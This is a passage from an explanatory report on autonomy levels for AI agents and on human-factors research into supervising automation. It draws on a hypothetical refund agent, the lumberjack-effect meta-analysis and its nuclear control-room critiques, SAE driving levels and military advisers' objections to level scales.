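| Orchestration of agents | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end |
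| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. They put eight in the highest category for actions and seven in the highest category for lack of human involvement. Their overall agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The pilot suggests that trained raters can read an agent's permission settings from its code fairly consistently, though the sample was small.

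The settings are still a poor guide to a supervisor's work. AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but a developer can add an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay. A clerk away from her desk would then approve by default. Some applications also consult a person through one agent while other agents work without asking anybody. Cihon and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest that this may depend on which actions require approval. They add that knowing how competent the intended users are would also improve the assessment, but code inspection cannot establish that.

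### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy by running the agent with a person, or another AI system, standing by to help. Their "assisted evaluation" finds the least involvement with which the agent reaches a chosen pass mark:

1. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, the standby user adds the kind of help that an approver gives, such as approvals and rejections, and keeps a record of it.
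3. If it still fails, the user adds a consultant's help in the next round, and so on down the levels until the agent passes.
4. The tester uses the record to match the user's involvement in the successful round to one of the five levels.

Placing an agent at level 1 this way takes five rounds. The tester can save effort by starting at the level where the agent seems to belong and then trying more help or less.

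Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent with a pass mark of 95 per cent. The agent gets 96 decisions in 100 right without help, so it passes in the first round and rates as level 5. The test comes with correct answers, so the tester can count the four errors, but the clerk has no such answers when the agent handles real requests. Suppose a full check takes her ten minutes, because she has to read the case and ask the warehouse whether the goods came back. If nothing flags the four errors, she can be sure of finding them only by checking all 100 decisions, which takes 1,000 minutes a day, more than two full shifts. If the agent reliably flags those four decisions and no others, it still rates as level 5, but the checks take her 40 minutes.

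An agent at a higher level can take more work to supervise than one at a lower level. Suppose a second agent gets only 94 of every 100 decisions right but flags all six errors and nothing else. It fails the first round but passes the second, when the standby user rejects the six flagged decisions, so it rates as level 4. Checking its flagged decisions takes an hour a day. The level 5 agent needs less help to reach the pass mark, but because it flags nothing, it takes nearly seventeen times as long to supervise.

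This happens because the procedure measures the help an agent needs to succeed, not the work of catching its errors. The procedure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision. If the retailer gave the agent a better model without changing the clerk's role, the agent might pass with less help and move up a level. In effect, the procedure finds the highest level at which the agent can perform well enough, and the retailer still has to decide whether to use it at that level.

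The retailer could learn more from assisted evaluation with a few changes. Testers already record the user's involvement, so they could also record how long each check took. If they withheld the correct answers from the standby user, they could count the errors she missed. Counting her interventions would not be enough. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes such a measure, the "human intervention rate", which is how often a supervisor has to step in with an approval, a reversal or another correction. If the clerk corrects all four of the day's refund errors, the share of cases with a correction is 4 per cent, but if she misses them all, it is zero and the agent looks better than it is.

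### Separate scales for autonomy and agency

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, which describe what an agent can perceive and affect. A level 1 agent can only work on the material somebody gives it. At level 2 it also has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources but not change them. A level 4 agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft record. A level 5 agent can make changes that are hard to undo, including final submissions and payments.

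Reversibility therefore belongs to the agency scale. Safin and Balta separate it from approval because a payment is equally hard to recover whether or not the organisation requires a person to approve it. They recommend "write staging", in which an agent's change remains a draft until somebody or something commits it. The retailer's one-day hold works in much the same way. It moves the refund agent from agency level 5 to level 4 while its autonomy stays the same, a difference that may not be visible from the five roles alone. The scale still doesn't record how long the hold lasts or whether anybody looks at the queue during it.

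Safin and Balta argue that organisations should choose the two levels together. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so it should have less power to do damage. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unattended because it cannot change any official record. For an agent that updates such records, they suggest having a person trigger each step. They present this as a qualitative guide and have not yet tested it across deployments.

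In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public-sector organisation used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. In one design, an expert approved every classification before the agent sent the email. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this check and sent the expert only the items in which the classifier had low confidence. Safin and Balta rate the agent at autonomy level 5 for high-confidence decisions and level 4 for the rest. The expert has far fewer items to read, but she no longer sees the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. Those reach the staff who receive the emails, and the designers relied on them to catch errors. These staff now do part of the supervision, but neither autonomy level describes their role.

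The two schemes also use the same number for different controls. A level 5 observer can only switch the agent off in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but can intervene in Safin and Balta's. A clerk who moved between two organisations with "level 5" agents would need to find out which scheme each used.

### Why designers and risk assessors use roles

Despite these gaps, role-based levels have a clear advantage over capability levels, because each one specifies what a person must do. A retailer that chooses level 4 knows that somebody must answer requests for approval, so it can assign a clerk, train her and give her the authority to refuse. If it knows only that the agent has reached the Expert level, it still has to work out what its staff must do. Naming a role also helps the retailer notice, before the agent pays any refunds, that nobody is responsible for approving them.

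Designers can also act on these levels directly. They may have little influence over a commercial model's capability, but they can add an approval step, a shared plan or an off-switch. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) similarly treats autonomy and authority as adjustable and recommends clear rules on when high-consequence tasks need human approval. Feng and colleagues' list of controls gives designers a minimum to build for each role, since even an attentive supervisor cannot do the job without them.

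Risk assessors have started to use the levels too. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five roles and treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. Any level 5 agent goes into the top tier, which calls for controls such as continuous monitoring and third-party validation. ARC also scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3, including reversibility and the scale of possible harm, and a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. In its illustrative ratings, a decision-support system at level 1 or 2 reaches that tier because it handles sensitive data.

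This approach makes up for some of what the roles omit, but it depends on careful scoring, and ARC's creators acknowledge that different users may reach different results. Their own example of a transaction agent shows that one score can change an agent's tier. They say such agents execute purchases and payments, and they place the typical one at level 3 and in the medium tier. But they give it 1 out of 3 for "action authority", which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would have put the agent in the top tier. A retailer that copied the example for its refund agent would miss the top tier's requirement for continuous monitoring.

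## Does more automation make the supervisor's job easier?

On most autonomy scales, a higher level means the agent does more and the person does less. Since the 1990s, human-factors researchers have tested whether this makes the supervisor's job easier. They give people the same task with different amounts of automation, then measure how well people perform, how hard the work feels and what happens when the automation fails.

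### Ranking systems by degree of automation

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments that three of them had published with another researcher in 2014. A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies. To compare systems as different as flight controls and medical aids, the researchers ranked them by degree of automation, using the four stages from gathering information to carrying out an action. They applied three rules:

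1. Within a stage, a higher level of automation counts as more automation.
2. Automating a later stage counts as more automation than automating an earlier one.
3. A system with higher levels and more automated stages therefore has a higher degree of automation.

Doing the task by hand ranked as zero automation. For example, hospital equipment that only alerts staff to abnormal symptoms has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the equipment also diagnoses the condition, higher still if it recommends a treatment, and highest if it delivers the drug through a pump.

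The rules cannot rank every pair of systems. One refund agent might analyse a claim completely and leave the decision to a clerk, while another does little analysis but suggests a decision. The first automates more of an early stage and the second more of a later one, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. None of the 18 experiments compared two such systems. The ranking also does not account for how quickly people have to respond.

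### What the 18 experiments found

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and then by result. They counted two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from 1, when the rankings agree completely, to −1, when one reverses the other. A tau of 0 means results neither rise nor fall consistently with automation.

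Suppose an experiment compares three versions of a system, and the most automated version does best while the other two tie. The three versions form three pairs. Tau is then:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q) = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.82

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in their results. For each outcome, the researchers averaged the taus from all the experiments that measured it and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

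| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Printed p-value | As the degree of automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | People and automation together usually did better while the automation worked |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 | .031 | People tended to do worse when they had to take over |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 | Work tended to feel easier, but the evidence is weak |
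| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | People tended to know less about what was happening |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The p-value for routine performance is well below .05, the one for failure performance is below it by less, and the one for situation awareness is borderline. The p-value for workload is above .05, although the meta-analysis rounds it to .05 in the text and treats it as weak support. The printed value also appears to be too low, because the test statistic for workload, −1.284, gives a p-value of about .11 for 12 experiments.

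The workload results also varied widely. Ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, did not change consistently in four and rose sharply in two. The idea that more automation feels easier therefore has the weakest statistical support of the four, though it seems the most obvious. Automating one task can give people new ones, such as setting up the system and checking what it is doing.

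The averages show how consistently results moved in one direction, but not how far. An automated system that was slightly better and one that was twice as good would receive the same rank if both differences were statistically significant. A tau of −.337 therefore does not mean performance fell by 34 per cent when the automation failed. Every experiment also counted equally, however many people took part.

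### The lumberjack effect

More automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. People have less reason to monitor a system that rarely goes wrong, and they may use the time it saves for other tasks. They then know less about the situation when they have to take over.

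According to slides published by NASA, people may cope badly with an unexpected failure because they don't notice it, don't understand it, or have lost the skill to deal with it. The slides link poor understanding partly to the "generation effect", people's tendency to remember what they have produced themselves better than what they were given. A clerk who reads an agent's refund decision can accept it without working out why the customer qualifies, which the clerk would have to do if they were deciding the refund themselves.

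Automation can still be worthwhile despite this trade-off. A retailer can weigh the benefit on ordinary days against the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. A cheap and rare failure may be worth accepting for a large saving in routine work. But the retailer needs to estimate the cost of failure based on the staff it will have after automation has changed their habits. They may be slower than the clerks who decided refunds by hand.

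### The step from analysis to action

The researchers looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger and found one possible boundary, between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. For example, a system that tells a doctor what is wrong with a patient is analysing information, while one that recommends a treatment is selecting an action, even if the doctor still has to approve it.

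Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on both sides of this boundary. In those six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance, compared with .51 across all the experiments, and −.90 for performance when the automation failed, compared with −.34. The researchers suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over. They recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever a takeover would matter.

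The figure for failure performance comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure what happened after a breakdown. The two had taus of −.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both. The average for the other seven experiments that measured failure performance is only −.17, which fits the idea that the boundary matters. But the boundary was found by searching through several possible explanations after the data were collected, and such searches can turn up patterns by chance.

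Most AI agents already select actions. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent plans and does most of the work from level 3 upwards, so consultants, approvers and observers all supervise agents beyond the boundary between analysis and action. If that boundary is real, moving from one of these levels to the next may affect supervisors' performance during failures less than crossing the boundary does. In that case, the levels would poorly distinguish easy takeovers from hard ones.

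This is an inference, because the meta-analysis did not cover AI agents or these levels, and some evidence goes against it. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people performed much worse after the automation failed if they had been given more of it (tau = −.84), even though the automation never crossed the boundary. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. A retailer would still be wise to test whether its clerks catch more bad refunds when they make their own decision before seeing the agent's.

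### Do the results apply to professionals?

Researchers disagree about whether levels of automation can predict how people will perform in real jobs. David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop such levels, defended a revised version of them in 2018. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, explains that designers need detailed accounts of how people respond to each level. He had, for example, expanded the car industry's levels to cover the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he thought drivers at level 3 should do more navigating, monitoring and intervening than the industry's definition assigned them.

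Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, but he considered levels "handy" and was reluctant to discard them until researchers had something better to offer designers. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified some parts of it and elaborated others. Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the original ten-level scale, was more doubtful. He argued that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

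Jamieson and Skraaning gave the sharpest reply in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that one of those four had used military personnel working outside their expertise. The other three used serving military personnel, airline pilots and air traffic controllers. When Jamieson and Skraaning added their own then-unpublished study of nuclear operators, they found little sign of the trade-off across the five experiments. The pilots did better with more automation, but the controllers showed no consistent change on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis could support predictions about simple work, but they objected to using it to design complex and dangerous systems.

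This evidence shows that the trade-off is unproven among professionals, but it is much weaker evidence that the trade-off is absent. The ranking method records a tie whenever a difference is not statistically significant, and small experiments often miss real differences. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. In the second, people tended to do worse with high automation (p = .07), but the ranking method counts that as a tie. The controllers' experiment had 20 participants, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but that difference was not significant either.

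Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone could assign a level to complex work consistently. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes their attempt to do so for six nuclear control-room scenarios from a 1998 experiment. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had already classified the scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this classification by measuring how many automatic devices were active, how long they ran and how much the operators did by hand. Different formulas gave different answers, none matched the experts' classification, and almost any classification was possible. An organisation that rates an agent by counting its automated steps could have the same problem.

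### The nuclear control-room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning published their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), using data that the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme, had collected in 2002. Eight crews of three licensed operators carried out written procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Each crew worked under four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual work and the others adding increasing help from software.

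The scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour. One valve stuck open, and the crew were supposed to close another valve to block the leak. The researchers then introduced a disturbance, such as an electrical fault or a failed pump, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. The stuck valve mattered again during both the disturbance and the shutdown. The valves and disturbances varied between versions of the scenario.

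The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the failure, or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported that cooperating with the software became harder as it did more, and that they had more of the difficulties people have when automation leaves them out of the work.

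In an earlier Halden experiment on automated procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how well participants handled failures, their workload or their situation awareness. Most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed operators working in crews, so the experiment is weaker evidence about control rooms.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2019 study:

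- **What failed:** The valve failed, not the software that helped the operators. Software that keeps working might well help a crew to deal with a broken valve.
- **How the study measured awareness:** After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
- **The operators' own ratings:** Their reports of difficulty supported the lumberjack effect, but the study gave them little weight.
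- **Statistical power:** Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- **Routine performance:** The study did not measure it, so it could not test whether a gain in routine work came with a loss after failure.

The objection about awareness is the strongest. A refund supervisor may know that delivery records matter without noticing that today's records are wrong, and she has to notice the error to stop a bad payment. The Halden researchers used a questionnaire because freezing a realistic simulation to ask questions interrupts the crew's work. But a rating at the end can include what operators learned after they had solved the problem, so the result doesn't show that they were more aware when the valve stuck.

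The objection about the valve is less convincing. The stuck valve kept the software from moving to its next step, so the crew did lose some of the software's help. Supervisors often have to deal with automation that is working correctly but cannot handle the situation.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted many indirect measures of awareness. To address statistical power, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance (p = .78 and .70). They reported a power of 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect on these crews less likely, but the study still lacks a measure of routine performance.

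They gave the operators' reports less weight because the lumberjack effect concerns performance, and people may dislike software simply because it is new. Those are fair reasons not to treat the reports as proof of worse performance. But the reports still matter for planning supervision, because crews may have kept their results steady by working harder or changing how they shared the work. An organisation with fewer or less experienced staff might not be able to do that.

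### What counts as a failure?

In the argument about the valve, researchers disagreed about what "automation failure" meant. Jamieson and Skraaning's own use of the term had changed. In 2018 they listed the operators' performance in the nuclear experiment as routine, and in 2019 they treated it as performance after a failure.

They took up the question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad to test predictions properly. After reviewing three aviation safety events, they proposed three categories:

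- **Elementary failures:** The automation loses a function, for example because its power supply fails.
- **Systemic failures:** Parts that depend on one another produce a bad result, as when a faulty sensor sends false data to a computer that is otherwise working.
- **Breakdowns in interaction:** The automation misleads people or hides what it is doing, for example by changing to a mode they do not expect.

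Fifteen commentaries followed. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to widen the subject to whole systems of people and machines. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a complementary classification based on whether a task calls for skill, rules or knowledge. The commentators agreed more widely that experiments use too few kinds of failure. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two that used systemic failures.

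The commentaries also renewed the dispute over the nuclear experiment. Every scenario included a stuck valve, so critics thought the crews would have expected one after the first. Other experiments have found that people often miss the first failure and do better with later ones. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews did not simply learn the answer. Some never found the right solution, and others took different amounts of time to apply it in each scenario. Even so, the experiment is a poor guide to how a supervisor would respond to her first failure after months of reliable service.

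Critics also pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58 per cent of them, pilots had lost track of the situation or were no longer actively involved in flying. This shows that experienced professionals can have the problem outside a laboratory. But a list of accidents leaves out the failures that pilots handled well, so it cannot show whether the problem becomes more common as automation increases.

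A refund supervisor has to respond very differently to each of the three categories. If the agent goes offline, she will notice at once and have to decide refunds by hand. If the warehouse system wrongly records parcels as returned, the agent will keep paying refunds, and she will have to notice that the records are wrong. If the agent starts applying a more generous holiday policy without telling her, she will have to work out why its decisions have changed. An autonomy level that describes only her normal role would be the same in all three cases.

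The 2014 meta-analysis measured failure performance only after a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand. That is closest to the agent going offline. By contrast, when the agent makes its usual four wrong refunds a day, it keeps working and nothing warns the clerk. The meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following bad advice as signs of lost situation awareness, and combined them with direct tests of what people knew. Neither the failure performance average nor the situation awareness average therefore gives a separate estimate of how often people miss errors that trigger no warning, which is what the refund supervisor most needs to know.

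### From control rooms to AI

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe reports that a study in a more realistic setting, where experts used a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, confirmed some of the laboratory results. This suggests that the effect is not limited to students.

Research on AI has raised the same concern about who does the thinking. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that AI meant to support a decision often ends up automating it, leaving the person a passive supervisor who may reflect and learn less. Their argument is close to the explanation for the action-selection boundary, but it concerns what may happen, and they don't measure how well people recover from an AI agent's mistakes.

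The study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to the refund supervisor's problem, because participants often missed defects that gave no warning. But every participant worked with an agent that wrote the code, so the study cannot show whether they would have found more defects if the AI had only analysed the problem and they had written the code themselves.

Showing people more of what automation is doing may help them, but perhaps less so with agents. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found the expected benefits when they made the automation of individual plant components more visible. A further experiment did not reproduce those benefits for automation that took control and carried out procedures, and they advised caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that behaves more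 like an agent. For a retailer, a clear display of the refund agent's steps may not make up for the clerk's lack of practice in deciding refunds.

### Why an easy day can be misleading

The lumberjack effect, in which automation that makes ordinary days easier also makes failures harder to handle, is reasonably well supported in simple laboratory tasks but remains disputed in complex professional work. Even if it does not hold in professional work, the degree of automation is a poor guide to how staff will cope with a failure. Either way, an organisation cannot conclude from a low rating of routine workload that supervision requires little attention or skill.

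Suppose the refund supervisor reads ten of the day's hundred cases, which takes her half an hour. She would probably rate her workload as low. If the agent goes offline for a day, she has to decide all hundred refunds herself. At her old pace of three minutes a case, this would take five hours. If lack of practice has slowed her to six minutes a case, it would take ten hours, which is longer than a normal shift.

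The retailer may still be right to use the agent. Reading ten cases instead of a hundred saves four and a half hours a day, or 1,125 hours over a year of 250 working days. That saving far outweighs one difficult day if late refunds only annoy customers. But the retailer still needs a clerk who can do the work without the agent, and her workload ratings from ordinary days don't measure whether she can. The retailer could find out by switching the agent off for a morning and timing her.

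## What happened when driving, aviation and the military used levels?

Carmakers and lawmakers still rely on autonomy levels, but several airlines rewrote policies that had been based on them, and advisers to the American military recommended dropping them. The disputed experiments on degrees of automation played little part in these decisions. The critics had found it hard to describe a person's job with a single number.

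### The driver's duty at each level

J3016, the driving standard that SAE International first issued in 2014, has six levels. They divide up the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the surroundings. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) summarises this division.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
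|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | At most warns the driver or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives throughout |
| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, in limited conditions | Does the rest of the driving, including watching the road |
| 2: Partial | Steers and controls speed, in limited conditions | Watches the road and the system constantly, and intervenes at once when necessary |
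| 3: Conditional | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | May stop watching, but must be ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4: High | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it cannot continue | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5: Full | Does the same on any road and in any conditions that a proficient driver could manage | Nothing |

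Most autonomy scales for AI agents are vague about how closely a supervisor must watch. J3016 is much clearer, at least about the difference between levels 2 and 3. The driver must supervise constantly at level 2 but can look away at level 3, so a level 3 system has to detect when it is near its limits and alert the driver early enough to take over. The summary definitions don't specify how many seconds people need, which is a question for experiments. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle may, for example, stop in its lane.

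The clerk who supervises the retailer's refund agent has a level 2 duty, because the agent's output doesn't reveal the four errors it makes each day. If the retailer lets her do other work until the agent asks for help, it has given her a level 3 duty even though the agent is a level 2 system.

### What a driving level promises

A level describes the job the system's designers expect the driver to do. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current text of J3016, a driver who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control "still has the role of driver". SAE wanted the levels to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and they impose no requirements on vehicles. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", according to the 2018 edition, quoted by Canellas and Haga, and the manufacturer assigns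 them based on what it intends the feature to do.

The level does not depend on the driver's behaviour, for good reason. If it did, a car would change level whenever its driver picked up a phone, and drivers could escape responsibility by not paying attention. But a manufacturer can therefore assign level 2 without showing that ordinary people can supervise the system for an hour on a motorway.

The level also applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. A driver who moves from a level 3 feature to a level 2 feature has to notice the change and start watching the road again. Canellas and Haga point out that this gives drivers more states to keep track of.

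### Is level 2 a job that people can do?

Walter Huang, an engineer at Apple, died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention, despite several warnings from the car. Canellas and Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and the military, counted six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles by the time they wrote, five of them involving Teslas with level 2 systems.

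Canellas and Haga argue that such accidents follow from the way level 2 divides the work. Engineers automate steering and speed because they can, and leave the driver to watch for hazards, judge when the automation is suitable, and take back the whole task immediately. Canellas and Haga call this "leftover allocation" and, like Bainbridge, warn that people cannot keep up monitoring for long periods. The driver also has to recognise when the system cannot handle a situation, often without being able to see its limits, and level 2 does not require the car to support the driver during a takeover.

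Canellas and Haga compare this to working with a teammate who has all the instructions for an assignment, while you know only that your teammate may stop at any moment, that you must then finish the work without notice, and that any failure will be entirely your fault. They make the comparison as part of a legal argument. A court may hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between a type of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. They think nearly 70 years of research had established such a link.

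Their argument explains how these crashes could happen, but we cannot conclude from six fatal accidents that level 2 is more dangerous than ordinary driving without comparing the distances driven. After one of the crashes, Tesla said that attentive drivers who were always ready to take control were safer with its Autopilot system than without it. That may be true, but it applies only to drivers who stay attentive, and Canellas and Haga say people cannot sustain that attention.

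Some of their criticism also applies more to the cars than to the levels, because a driver would have the same difficult job if J3016 had never given it a number. But the number can affect what manufacturers build. When Canellas and Haga wrote, level 2 was the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation, so a manufacturer that wanted to avoid regulation had a reason to leave supervision to the driver, whether or not drivers were good at it.

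### What drivers do when the car steers

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, that compared level 2 with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total. The paper reports each difference as a standardised mean change, which is the difference divided by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive number in the table means that the measure was higher at level 2 than in manual driving.

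| Outcome | Independent samples | Average change at level 2 | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, such as using a phone | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

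Drivers' workload hardly changed when the car took over both steering and speed. The confidence interval is narrow enough that even a small average difference is unlikely. Vasta and Biondi had expected manual driving to be harder work, and they suggest that supervising the system adds its own tasks.

The measures behind this average disagree somewhat. Drivers' ratings suggested that level 2 was slightly easier, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .093). Tests of how quickly drivers responded to a signal suggested that level 2 was slightly more demanding (0.13, p = .019). Slow responses usually indicate a high workload, but Vasta and Biondi warn that they can also come from having too little to do. When drivers had a second task in both modes, they rated level 2 as clearly easier, with a difference of 0.58. A driver who makes a phone call while supervising the car may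 therefore feel that she has attention to spare.

The finding about where drivers looked is the most reliable of the three. It held for glances at the road, at the instrument panel and elsewhere, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured studies with large effects. They did find signs of this bias in the studies of workload and side activities. The evidence on side activities is also weaker than it looks from the overall figure, because that figure depends heavily on three simulator samples. On real roads, the average difference was small and could have been due to chance.

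Even the road studies may not show how people drive when nobody is watching. Drivers could choose when to use the automation in only one of the 41 studies, and an experimenter was present in all the others. Drivers are probably more careful with a researcher in the car, so they may look away more when alone.

Looking away doesn't always cause harm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration treats a task as distracting if drivers must look away for more than two seconds at a time and more than 12 seconds in total. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres in two seconds. The pooled results show that drivers looked away more, but not how often they exceeded those limits or failed to see a hazard.

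These results support part of Canellas and Haga's case. Level 2 requires constant supervision, but drivers supervise less closely when they use it. Measuring workload alone would not have shown this, since the average stayed about the same. Vasta and Biondi left out level 3, partly because they found only one study that compared it with manual driving on real roads.

### Categories built around the driver's task

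Critics of J3016 have proposed categories based on what the person has to do. Warg and colleagues describe two such proposals, one from the safety engineer Philip Koopman and one from the driving technology company Mobileye.

| The person's task | Koopman's category | Mobileye's category |
|---|---|---|
| Drives, with help from the car | Driver assistance | Eyes-on/hands-on |
| Watches the road and intervenes | Supervised automation | Eyes-on/hands-off |
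| Stays in the car but need not watch the road | None | Eyes-off/hands-off |
| Has no part in the driving | Autonomous operation | No driver |
| Guards against the dangerous behaviour of a car under test | Vehicle testing | None |

Koopman would limit supervised automation to what ordinary drivers can supervise. With present technology, he would allow it only to keep the car in its lane and control its speed on highways. He considers turning at an intersection too dangerous because an ordinary driver could not be relied on to correct a mistake. Under J3016, by contrast, the manufacturer decides what the feature does, and the driver's duty follows from that decision.

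Koopman's testing category also takes account of skill. A test driver expects the car to misbehave and is specially trained to deal with it, so she can supervise a system that would be unsafe with an ordinary owner. SAE International covers that skill in a separate document, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), which sets out a procedure for examining and certifying people who test automated vehicles. Two drivers can therefore use the same level of automation with very different qualifications.

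Drivers can tell from Mobileye's category names whether they can take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. The eyes-off category also requires the car to stop safely by itself if the driver fails to take over when it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions. The driver is then needed only for problems that don't threaten safety, such as getting the car moving again after it has stopped for a police officer's signal, and she can take a minute to do that. The safe stop gives her extra time, just as the retailer's one-day payment hold gives the clerk time to read a case.

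Neither set of categories measures attention. A driver can have her eyes on the road while thinking about something else, just as a clerk can open every refund case without reading it. Zenseact, a driving-software company, divides functions even more simply, into supervised and unsupervised. This division shows clearly who is responsible, but it puts an easy supervisory job in the same category as an impossible one.

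None of these schemes was as widely accepted as SAE's J3016 when Warg and colleagues wrote in 2023, and J3016 is itself due for revision. The current edition of its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, dates from 2021. Work on the next ISO/SAE edition began in August 2023 and has produced a committee draft.

### Why military advisers wanted to abandon levels

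The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the American defence secretary, went further than the critics of J3016 and recommended that the Department of Defense stop using autonomy levels altogether. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), followed a task force's review of many department-funded studies of levels.

Its main objection is that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. It also objects to the idea that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission. Several functions run at once, and people and computers can share each of them differently. A drone might follow its route automatically while a person searches its video for a target and a commander decides whether to fire, which puts the system at several levels at once. The division of work can also change between take-off, the main part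 of the mission and landing.

The refund agent has a smaller version of the same problem. It could fetch order records without telling anybody, pay refunds under $50 and report them afterwards, and wait for approval above that amount. These functions belong at different levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the retailer gave the whole agent the highest of these levels, the rating would leave out the approvals the clerk has to make, while the lowest would leave out the refunds paid before she sees them.

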